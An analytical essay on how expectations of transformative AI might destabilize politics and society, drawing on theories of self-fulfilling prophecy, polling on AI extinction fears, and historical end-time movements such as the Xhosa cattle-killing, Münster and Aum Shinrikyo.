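# How Expecting Transformative AI Could Destabilize Politics and Society

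## What the worry is and how it can be tested

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be able to do almost any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. Among people who expect such systems soon, some look forward to abundance and an end to disease, or even death. Others think a superintelligent system would kill everyone. Many think both outcomes are possible and assign a probability to each.

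The worry is that expecting transformative AI could lead people to act in ways that harm themselves and others. Someone who is sure that the world has five years left in its present form may stop saving, cut ties with family, join a closed group of fellow believers or decide that violence against an AI company is self-defense. Officials who share this belief may seek emergency powers. These harms can occur whether or not the forecast is right. Optimistic forecasts can cause them too, since a person who expects limitless wealth by 2031 has as little reason to pay into a pension as one who expects extinction.

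### How a belief has real effects

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief, false at first, that makes people act so that it comes true. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet are different because they do not change its orbit. The early twentieth-century American sociologist W. I. Thomas expressed the underlying idea when he wrote, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated it with an invented bank that is sound in 1932 when a rumor spreads that it is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so when people who believe the rumor hurry to withdraw their money and others see the line and join it, the bank becomes insolvent within two days. Merton added that whoever spread the rumor can then cite the failure as proof of having been right all along.

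Depositors can cause a bank run without being foolish or certain that the bank will fail. Biggs points out in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) that a depositor who withdraws needlessly loses little, while one who stays loses everything if the rumor is true, so a sensible person withdraws on weak evidence. The stakes are similarly lopsided for a forecast of extinction, so someone who gives it a one in ten chance may still feel bound to act on it.

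Biggs calls a belief self-fulfilling only if it leads people to act in ways that make it true, and only if at least some of the people involved mistake the order of events and think the belief simply reflected the facts. Most of the harms at issue here fall outside that definition. A man who attacks an engineer because he expects AI to kill everyone does not bring extinction any closer, but the attack is still, in Thomas's broad sense, a harmful consequence of his belief.

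Some cases do come close to a self-fulfilling prophecy in the strict sense. Merton mentioned two nations that think war between them "inevitable". Each arms to defend itself and sees the other's defense as a threat, and the stockpiles help to bring on the war. Two governments that each expected the other to reach superintelligence first could enter the same spiral. Expecting AGI may also help to bring it about. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor notes the irony that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential proponent of the view that superintelligence would by default exterminate humanity, inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found the laboratories now building advanced AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the promise of AGI attracts investment and political attention long before AGI exists,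 and so helps to create it. The paper's doubts about whether AGI is feasible look weaker after the progress of 2026, but this mechanism does not depend on them.

A forecast can also fail because people act on it, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy." The Millennium Bug is the usual example. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would crash on January 1, 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, some households bought generators and guns, and the day passed quietly. The sociologist James Hughes, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers this a good use of end-time anxiety, though he grants that people still argue over how much of the spending was necessary. Those who warn about AI mostly hope for a similar outcome, so an estimate of the harm their warnings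 do must also account for any harm they prevent.

### The likeness to end-time belief

Scholars of religion study expectations like these as millenarianism, the belief that a wholly different order will soon replace the present one. The word goes back to the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars now also apply it to Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim and secular movements. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), a reference entry, uses categories from the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger. In catastrophic millenarianism, a disaster must destroy the present order before the new one can begin. In progressive millenarianism, people bring about the new order through steady improvement, often believing that they are carrying out a divine plan. Wessinger's scheme also has an "avertive" form, in which the right human response can still prevent the catastrophe.

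The hope that AI will end disease and poverty if engineers keep working on it fits the progressive form well. Extinction with nothing after it fits neither of the main forms, because both expect a better world to follow. Campaigners who want to slow or halt AI development so that humanity survives it come closest to the avertive form.

The most detailed argument that predictions about AI are akin to religious apocalypse comes from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) takes three marks of early Jewish and Christian apocalypse (alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and purified bodies to live in it) and finds all of them in popular books on robotics. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) traces them in the writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men hold that the human body learns slowly,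 forgets quickly and then dies, and that technology will end this misery. They expect machines to surpass us, people to copy their minds into machines and live on as software, and enough computing power to bring back even the dead as replicas. Almost none of the writers in this tradition believe in the biblical God, but they keep the apocalyptic story and present its ending as inevitable. Geraci thinks this matters whether or not the predictions come true, because such popular science influences how the public sees robots and why governments and companies pay for them.

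Geraci contrasts America with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rites when factories brought in their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, a potential for enlightenment. Robots became part of religious life there without the expectation of a final upheaval. If that is right, the technology alone does not determine the stories people tell about it. But the evidence is thin, because Geraci relies on books and anecdotes and does not measure what ordinary Japanese or Americans believed. The American books also date from 1988 to 2005, and people who make forecasts about AI today argue on other grounds.

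Still, three of the shared features carry over to the present. The predicted change is total and near, usually within the lifetime of the person predicting it, and a small number of people understand what is coming while the rest live as normal. In Hughes's account, some versions even have a secular counterpart of the Christian Rapture, in which those who adopt life extension early enough survive to have their minds copied and everyone else is left behind.

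Forecasts of AGI lack two features of apocalyptic and millenarian movements. The first is a fresh revelation passed on by someone with special authority, which CenSAMM lists among the traits that recur in such movements across cultures. AGI forecasts rest on trends in computing power and test results, which an outsider can check. The second is a fixed text. Unlike scripture, forecasts can state how uncertain they are. Soon after *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, came out in 2025, its team explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032.

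That difference exists among forecasters but shrinks as their forecasts spread. Landau-Taylor describes how journalists, activists and novelists drop the caveats, partly because the vivid version sells and partly because they never followed the careful one. A reader who knows only that eminent experts expect the end within a few years believes it on authority, much as a churchgoer might.

### What the likeness proves

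Some critics discount AI warnings because they resemble older stories about the end of the world. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) sets out a six-stage plot (a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a saving intervention, utopia) and matches AI forecasts to each stage. It concludes that the warnings deserve less weight in policy and more interest as a sign of old anxieties. Landau-Taylor argues that since the First World War, Western publics have expected technology to destroy civilization through air war, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming, and have lost interest in each threat after twenty or thirty years. On this view, people have always wanted more of these stories than were available.

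Thelot's argument is the weaker of the two. The six stages are so loose that they could fit an asteroid, and the essay illustrates two of them with an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second. Because the stages can also describe a real danger, they can't separate true warnings from false ones. The match also combines the views of people who disagree with each other, since the utopia comes mostly from optimists and the threat to survival mostly from pessimists. Anyone who simply expects extinction has no sixth stage.

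The historical argument deserves more respect, but it supports less than it seems to. Some predicted disasters failed to arrive because people took the warnings seriously. By Landau-Taylor's own account, smog and river pollution receded after wealthy countries made industry install filters and treat its waste. The historical record also cannot contain a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. People would have survived to record lesser disasters, such as the mass famines that the biologist Paul Ehrlich expected in the 1970s, so the failure of those predictions does count against the people and methods behind them.

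If people readily accept stories about the end of the world, then the fact that many accept this one is weak evidence that it is true. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to experts' gut feeling that it is close. The likeness to such stories does not affect the technical argument. Hughes, who thinks that techno-utopians and techno-pessimists alike show the old habits of mind, makes a similar point, noting that fear during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was entirely reasonable, however apocalyptic it sounded. He would use the likeness to check one's own thinking for four errors: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalism, and the messianic conviction that one person or group has a unique part to play. Landau-Taylor also wants each prediction judged on its technical merits, and judges that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilization.

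The technical evidence that AI is improving quickly is strong. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. In the same month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, amended its S-1, the filing that American companies make before they sell shares to the public. The amended filing said that Anthropic had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that accelerates AI progress. The company based this more on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for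 future models than on anything it had observed in current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, by a company that has inside knowledge but also a financial interest in attracting investors. This evidence doesn't show that AI will lead to extinction or paradise, but people who expect enormous change within a few years have real evidence for their view and may be right.

### Separating the belief from the technology

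Harms from expecting transformative AI are hard to attribute because AI is already changing lives. A person may do something desperate in response to what it has done or to what they think it will do. The test is whether the harm would have occurred with the same technology but without the belief. This adapts Biggs's test for self-fulfilling prophecies, which is to change the belief, hold everything else constant, and see whether the outcome changes.

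Even Merton's example of a sound bank ruined by a rumor does badly on this test. Economic historians have compared American banks that failed in the 1930s, including in the Chicago panic of 1932, with banks that survived, and found that the two groups already differed before the panics. Solvent banks could survive, even after suspending withdrawals, because large depositors were better informed and stayed calm. Biggs finds scant evidence that runs often ruined sound banks. Runs did force some sound banks to suspend temporarily. By one estimate, state deposit insurance in the 1920s halved the number of suspensions that regulators blamed on runs, but those were a small share of all suspensions. Rumors therefore did some harm, but less than Merton's example suggests.

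Biggs lists several ways to run the test. Researchers can change people's beliefs in an experiment, though subjects are hard to fool, so the true effect is probably at least as large as the measured one. They can follow the same people or institutions over time and control for their earlier condition. Or they can look for a natural experiment, a case in which events have already separated the belief from the facts. There is at least one such case involving AI. In 2010 a member of LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking, argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. No such system existed, so the distress can only have come from the idea. However, the harm was small, and the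 evidence for it is Yudkowsky's own statement.

Cases from 2025 and 2026 are seldom so clear, because other causes are present. A graduate who gives up on a career may have read about superintelligence, or may have found that the entry-level jobs no longer exist. Someone who vandalizes a data center may fear extinction, or may resent the electricity bill, the noise and the water use. Older ideologies also make the cause harder to identify. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, mailed bombs to scientists and engineers decades before ChatGPT, out of a hatred of industrial society that did not depend on any forecast of AGI. Hughes warned in 2008 that similar violence would follow wherever people gave particular scientists or firms a role in their end-time story.

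Mental illness is the hardest of these to handle. A delusional person might have fixated on something else if AI had not been in the news, but the belief about AI could still determine whom they attack and when. Asking only whether they would have attacked someone anyway will therefore sometimes miss part of the belief's effect.

People can also use a belief to excuse what they would have done anyway. Biggs raises this possibility about Merton's other example, the white Americans who denied black children decent schools on the claim that the children were less intelligent. If hatred and fear were the real motives, those whites might not have paid for equal schools even if they had changed their minds about intelligence, and the belief explains little. The same could be true of a government that cites superintelligence to justify new powers. The best evidence is what its officials were asking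 for before they took up the subject of AGI.

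## How many people expect it, and how firmly

The damage that expecting transformative AI can do depends partly on how many people expect it and whether they would act on that belief. In American polls from 2023 to 2026, the share of the public that feared or expected extinction by AI ranged from 27% to 73%. Much of that spread comes from the wording of the questions.

### How the wording changes the answer

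The lowest figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Other pollsters asked milder questions. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would end the human race. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports concern that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival." YouGov also asked, for Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity, according to a blog essay, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Politico asked how large that chance was, in a poll covered by Landymore (2026) in *The Majority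 of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* and by Common Dreams in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

| Poll | Date | People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News, in SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
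| The Argument, in Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, in Common Dreams | September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

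People can be concerned about something because they think it is probable or because they think it would be terrible, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can honestly answer "very concerned." One person may use "moderate" to mean 10% and another to mean 40%. Even the two polls that used the word "likely" differ by 26 points. The difference between registered voters and adults in general is probably too small to halve the figure. The answer options may matter more, because the Yahoo figure includes everyone who picked "somewhat likely."

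An earlier YouGov survey suggests that people use these words loosely. It asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figure was 62% for an act of God, 44% for AI and 25% for an alien invasion. Since a quarter of the public said this about aliens, The Argument's 27% for AI is weak evidence of strong conviction. Answers can also contradict each other. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. That was a smaller share than had been concerned about AI alone in 2023, even though AI is a technology.

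### When people expect it

When people expect transformative AI matters as much as whether they expect it, because someone who expects superintelligence in sixty years has little reason to stop saving or leave school. The most careful study of expected dates is a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025). It drew 1,026 responses from a random sample of 4,046 adults between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six outcomes and, if so, how soon.

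Most respondents (71.6%) said AI would never lead to AGI, which the survey described as computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and 66.1% said the same of superintelligent machines beyond human control. Most of them still expected AI to matter, since 82.6% of the sample expected it to bring major medical breakthroughs. About 34% expected uncontrollable superintelligence at some point, but fewer than 10% expected it within ten years.

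The Swedish figures call for caution because three quarters of the people invited did not reply, and the answers predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026. "All types of jobs" is also a demanding test. The Swedish study cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of every occupation being automated only by 2116. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job. Those answers are hard to reconcile, and many respondents probably judged each question separately.

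Americans answered a looser question very differently. In the YouGov survey of early 2026, 46% thought a technology would probably eventually become more intelligent than people, and another 19% said this had already happened. The answers may differ because opinion has shifted since 2024, because the countries differ, or because people find "more intelligent" easier to accept than "can do every job."

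### How settled these opinions are

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked a national sample about AI twice in 2026. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, 17% of 1,330 adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over ten years and 42% expected a negative one. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports nearly the same results for June and July, at 18% and 39%.

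However, individual people's answers changed a good deal, which the averages don't show. The researchers could compare the answers of 1,241 people who took part in both rounds. The correlation between their two ten-year forecasts of AI's effect was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people ranked in exactly the same order both times and 0 would mean no relation. People's reports of how often they used AI were about as stable (0.66). In the four months between the rounds, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, by far the largest change among the questions that the center repeated.

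Opinion of AI has worsened fastest among young adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of those aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Among all adults, 39% think so, about the same as in 2023.

Trust is low across these polls. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few thought one party would handle AI better than the other.

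Most of the public wants fairly moderate measures. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI development, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

### Beliefs about the end of the world

AI is only one of the ways people expect the world to end. Psychologists who studied such expectations mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. Matthew Billet, then a doctoral candidate at the University of British Columbia, and three colleagues suspected that this lumped together different beliefs. They built a questionnaire to separate them, the End of World Beliefs Scale, and published the results in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The research included more than 3,400 people in the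 United States and Canada, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes six pilot studies followed by a main survey of 1,409 American adults, for which the team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

Each participant in the main survey filled in the scale and then read about one of five kinds of global risk, which the researchers assigned at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Unregulated AI came under the last of these. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much harm from it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a massive part of the national budget. The table combines the findings in Petrova with those in the university's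 press release, UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*

| Dimension | What it measures | What went with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Rating the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme measures |
| Anthropogenic causality | Whether humans will cause it | Rating the risk as more severe, and more support for extreme measures |
| Theogenic causality | Whether God or another supernatural force will cause it | Less support for extreme measures |
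| Personal control | How much influence one has over it | More acceptance of dramatic government and economic intervention |
| Emotional valence | Whether the end will be good or bad | For those who saw it as good, more tolerance of the risk but also more support for extreme measures |

Nearly a third of the main sample thought the world would end in their lifetime. The team deliberately recruited a religiously varied group, including Muslims, Jews and evangelical Protestants, so the national proportion may differ. Nonreligious participants thought the end was further off than religious participants did.

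Billet's participants tended to be more willing to support drastic action if they expected the end of the world soon. Only the belief that God or another supernatural force would bring about the end went with less support for prevention. Extinction by AI would be caused by humans, so this evidence suggests that people who expect it soon would be more inclined to demand emergency measures than to sit back. The last row of the table puzzles even the researchers, who might have expected people who welcome the end to do nothing about it.

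The study is correlational, so it cannot show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. Billet's team randomly assigned the risks but only measured the beliefs. Someone already frightened of nuclear war might conclude both that the end is near and that the government should take extreme measures, in which case the fear produced both answers. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism, which makes those explanations less likely, but they could not rule out every other cause or establish which attitude came first. Respondents also risked nothing by agreeing to martial law on a questionnaire. AI was only one example within one of the five kinds of risk, so the results show how believers in some kind of apocalypse respond to global risks in general, and provide little evidence about people who expect AI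 in particular to bring it.

### Where the expectation comes from

An autumn 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that Americans got their information about advanced AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. News can move opinion quickly. In 2016, 5% of Britons put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) recorded a sudden rise in that share after ChatGPT became famous and senior figures in the field signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Because the technology and the warning arrived together, it is impossible to tell from these figures how much each contributed.

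The most widely heard warnings come from people inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. In a public post, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work may wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the post drew more than a hundred million views within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years was more than one in ten. Over two dozen members of Congress called for action. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down.

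Such warnings persuade many people who distrust the industry. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. This may be partly because a warning sounds more sincere when the speaker loses something by giving it. Coxon gave up the company shares promised as part of the job by leaving two months before they were due.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue at book length that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. Duncan, a software engineer and a harsh critic of the movement around Yudkowsky, argues that the loudest warnings come from this one subculture, whose members now work in the laboratories, the safety institutes and the charities that fund them. If so, agreement among these experts is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently, though the view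 could still be right.

It is unclear how much the events of September 2026 changed public opinion, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question about extinction just before and just after Coxon's resignation. Quinnipiac did ask in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers hardly changed. Over a longer period, liberals and conservatives have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so the difference may reflect whom they listen to, since President Trump, a Republican, has opposed slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage.

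### Belief without urgency

Voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were barely more likely than others to treat it as a political priority, according to The Argument's figures. They made up 27% of the electorate, and 25% of the electorate both held this view and left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who held it and listed AI. About 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% or 6% of everyone else. The comparison is approximate because the published figures are rounded.

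When AI becomes a political priority for people, it seems to be because of jobs and prices. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of the public worry that the government has no plan to manage the loss of whole industries. AI came only 29th in the same firm's ranking of 39 issues by importance to voters, which Gizmodo covered, but it had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue.

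SmarterArticles finds a similar gap in everyday behavior, noting that 85% of people in the Yahoo poll who had used chatbots thought them at least somewhat helpful. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person's refusal to use a chatbot does not make extinction any less likely, so a sincere believer can keep using one without contradiction. The ranking of issues is better evidence, because people had to weigh AI against other things they care about, and what they do with their savings would be better still.

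The gap has several possible reasons. Some people may never have thought about the question before the pollster called. Others may believe their answer but place the danger far off, as most of the Swedish believers did, or think that nothing they do will help. Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll for The Argument, instead favor the explanation that voters treat AI as a theoretical danger until they see its effects in their own lives. The same poll has some evidence for this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

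This evidence counts against the fear that a large part of the public will soon act on a belief that AI will cause human extinction. In the Politico poll, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, which would be more than 40 million American adults. If most of them felt as sure of dying as a patient with a terminal diagnosis, AI would rank higher than 29th among political issues.

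That could change fast. Jain compares AI with abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it. Polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the ruling. Yank-Jacobs worries that the equivalent event for AI would be a crisis.

National polls also cannot detect small groups of committed believers. If 10,000 American adults were ready to give up their jobs, families or freedom because of what they expect from AI, a poll of 3,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including even one of them.

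## How end-time beliefs have led to upheaval

Past end-time movements are a better guide than polls to what people do once they are sure that the world is about to change completely. In southern Africa in the 1850s, believers slaughtered the herds they lived on. In the 1530s Anabaptists, radical Protestants who baptized adults, took over a German city and held it until its people were starving. In 1995 members of a Japanese religious group released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

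### The Xhosa cattle-killing

By April 1856, the Xhosa, a people of what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape, had resisted colonial expansion for nearly eighty years. That month a teenage girl named Nongqawuse said that two strangers had spoken to her while she was guarding the fields against birds, and had given the names of men who died long ago. The Xhosa historian William Gqoba recorded their message in 1888, and *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) treats his account as the only reliable one. The strangers said the whole nation would rise from the dead if people killed all their living cattle, which witchcraft had defiled. They also told people to stop planting, dig new grain pits and build new houses and cattle folds. Other promises soon followed, including that the old would become young, the blind would see, and livestock, food and clothing would come out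 of the ground.

Nobody believed Nongqawuse at first. According to South African History Online's *Cattle Killing Movement*, her uncle Mhlakaza took the message to the chiefs, and in July the Xhosa king, Sarhili, visited their homestead and then told his people to obey. The killing still began cautiously. A colonial report that Peires quotes suggests that Sarhili kept his corn and slaughtered only the herds where cattle disease had already broken out. Other owners sold their animals.

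The prophets had named August 16, 1856, as the day of the resurrection. When nothing happened, Sarhili said it was because people had sold cattle instead of sacrificing them, so believers began to sacrifice theirs. More dates passed, and the prophets blamed those who had kept their herds. In January 1857, Sarhili slaughtered his own cattle en masse. Some believers bought new spades and hoes for the age to come but refused to break the ground with them. Believers who lost faith at this point could not resume their old lives, because their cattle were dead and the planting season had passed.

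Since the prophecy depended on everyone's obedience, believers saw anyone who kept cattle as denying the nation its resurrection. The dispute split families. Some unbelievers killed part of their herds out of fear, and Sandile, a wavering chief, expelled unbelievers from his district. In March 1857, as hunger spread, believers attacked two homesteads, killed the men and took their cattle.

Peires estimates that 400,000 cattle were killed, 40,000 people starved to death, and at least another 40,000 left home in search of food. He also estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men took part. The sources for the totals are thin. The number of cattle comes from a letter that a colonial official wrote in January 1857, four months before the killing ended, and the number of deaths comes from a newspaper and a bishop. Both numbers agree with Peires's own estimates, however. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and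 dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000 cattle and also puts deaths at 40,000. Two of Peires's critics, Bradford and Qotole (2008), in *Ingxoxo enkulu ngoNongqawuse (A Great Debate about Nongqawuse's Era)*, say only that tens of thousands died. The critics disagree with him mostly about causes.

Sir George Grey, governor of the neighboring Cape Colony, made the disaster worse. According to South African History Online, Grey stopped an official from arranging a confrontation between the prophets and the Xhosa leaders, and ordered magistrates not to help the unbelievers. Once the famine came, he suppressed private charity and had officials give rations only to people who signed up to work for colonists. He jailed chiefs, sent troops into Sarhili's starving country and settled white farmers on Xhosa land. Grey wrote that the colony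 could draw "very great permanent advantages" from what had happened. He justified his actions by claiming that the chiefs had ordered the slaughter to drive their people into war, but historians have found no evidence of such a plot. In December 1857, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the colonial secretary in London blamed a "so-styled prophet".

The belief does not explain the whole toll. Cattle disease spread across Africa without causing a similar catastrophe elsewhere, which is good evidence that the prophecy mattered. But if the governor had sent food, he would have saved many of those who starved. According to Kros (2022), in *Jeff Peires Reprises 'The Dead Will Arise' for History in Public Life*, Peires lays the blame squarely on the colonists, above all Grey.

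### Why so many Xhosa believed it

The disease was lungsickness, a bacterial infection that arrived in 1853 with bulls shipped from Europe. Cattle carried it for months without symptoms and then slowly suffocated. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 animals. Peires argues that the prophecy explained the disease in terms the Xhosa already accepted. They believed that serious disease had a moral cause, such as witchcraft, and that sacrifice could put things right. Missionaries had spread the idea of a general resurrection, and earlier Xhosa prophets had combined it with older beliefs about ancestors. Owners who expected their herds to die anyway also gave up little by killing them. Peires concludes that the beliefs were "neither irrational nor atavistic", and that this is probably why they were so deadly.

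In *The Dead Will Arise* (1989), Peires compared the chiefs' responses with what had happened to them. The table regroups his comparison, which South African History Online reprints.

| Chiefs | Lungsickness | Land after the frontier wars | Religion | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarhili, Mhala, Phatho | Heavy | Unchanged | Precolonial | Believed |
| Maqoma, Bhotomane | Heavy | Severe losses | Precolonial | Believed |
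| Sandile, Feni | Arrived late | Severe losses | Precolonial | Wavered |
| Anta | Light | Severe losses | Precolonial | Refused |
| Toyise | Heavy | Gained | Precolonial | Refused |
| Kama | Heavy | Gained | Christian | Refused |
| Dyani Tshatshu | Heavy | Unchanged | Christian | Refused |
| Mfengu chiefs | Heavy | Large gains | Christian leanings | Refused |

Cattle disease predicts which chiefs believed the prophecy better than loss of land does. Three of the five believing chiefs had lost no land in the wars, but all five had lost many cattle to disease. Every chief with such heavy cattle losses believed unless he had gained land or become a Christian. People seem to have accepted the prophecy when they were suffering a disaster and had no stake in the existing order. This pattern comes from a dozen rows of data that Peires filled in knowing the outcome, and it covers only chiefs, whose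 subjects did not always follow them.

Bradford and Qotole doubt that disease was so important. They translated the debate that followed Gqoba's article and found that its Xhosa and colonial contributors gave lungsickness a single sentence. They date the movement from 1850, before the disease arrived, and put Nongqawuse at its center, whereas Peires sees Mhlakaza as the main driver. Peires also identified Mhlakaza as Wilhelm Goliath, a Christian convert who had been an archdeacon's servant. Davies (2007), in *Raising the dead*, calls this identification a "delusion". If the movement did start earlier, lungsickness would explain when it peaked but not why it existed. On either account, war, lost land and hope of deliverance came before the disease.

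### The kingdom of Münster

In February 1534 Anabaptists won control of the council of Münster, a city in northwestern Germany. Rebaptism was then a capital crime in the Holy Roman Empire. Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, taught that God would destroy the world by Easter and spare only Münster, the New Jerusalem. Believers came from the Netherlands and the surrounding country, and the new rulers expelled townspeople who refused baptism. The city's prince-bishop responded by laying siege.

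At Easter Matthys rode out with a few companions against the besiegers, who killed him. The movement survived under Jan of Leiden, a young tailor who executed opponents, introduced polygamy and made himself king. The Anabaptists had already abolished private money and pooled their goods, and the expulsions had made enemies of their former neighbors, so surrender offered them little. By the spring of 1535 people were starving. According to the historian Norman Cohn, the king promised deliverance by Easter, and when none came he said he had meant a spiritual one. The bishop's troops got in that June and killed most of the defenders. The victors tortured the king and two of his associates to death and hung their bodies from a church tower in iron cages, which are still there.

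### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose founder, Shoko Asahara, claimed to be fully enlightened and an infallible prophet. He predicted that Armageddon, a final battle, would destroy the world as people know it, and that communities of enlightened followers would survive and establish Shambala, a Buddhist version of the millennial kingdom. Some followers gave up ordinary life and moved into the group's communes.

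Wessinger (1998), in *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, argues that Asahara caused much of the pressure on the movement himself. He required an impossible number of people to become monks and nuns. He had also staked his standing on his prophecy of Armageddon, so it had to come true. Members murdered people to stop defections and silence critics, and the leaders built up weapons. On March 20, 1995, members released sarin, a nerve gas, on several Tokyo subway trains, killing twelve people by the count at the time and injuring more than 5,000. Their immediate purpose was to prevent a massive police raid on the communes. Police arrested the leaders before they could attempt anything larger.

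Wessinger thinks that relatives, campaigners against cults, reporters and the police added to the danger by making members feel besieged. But they had good reason to put pressure on Aum, because it was killing people. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion whose early work Wessinger relies on, traces the violence to an incident inside the movement in 1988, when a follower died during ascetic training and the leaders concealed the death. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), argued that Asahara moved from predicting the end to trying to bring it about.

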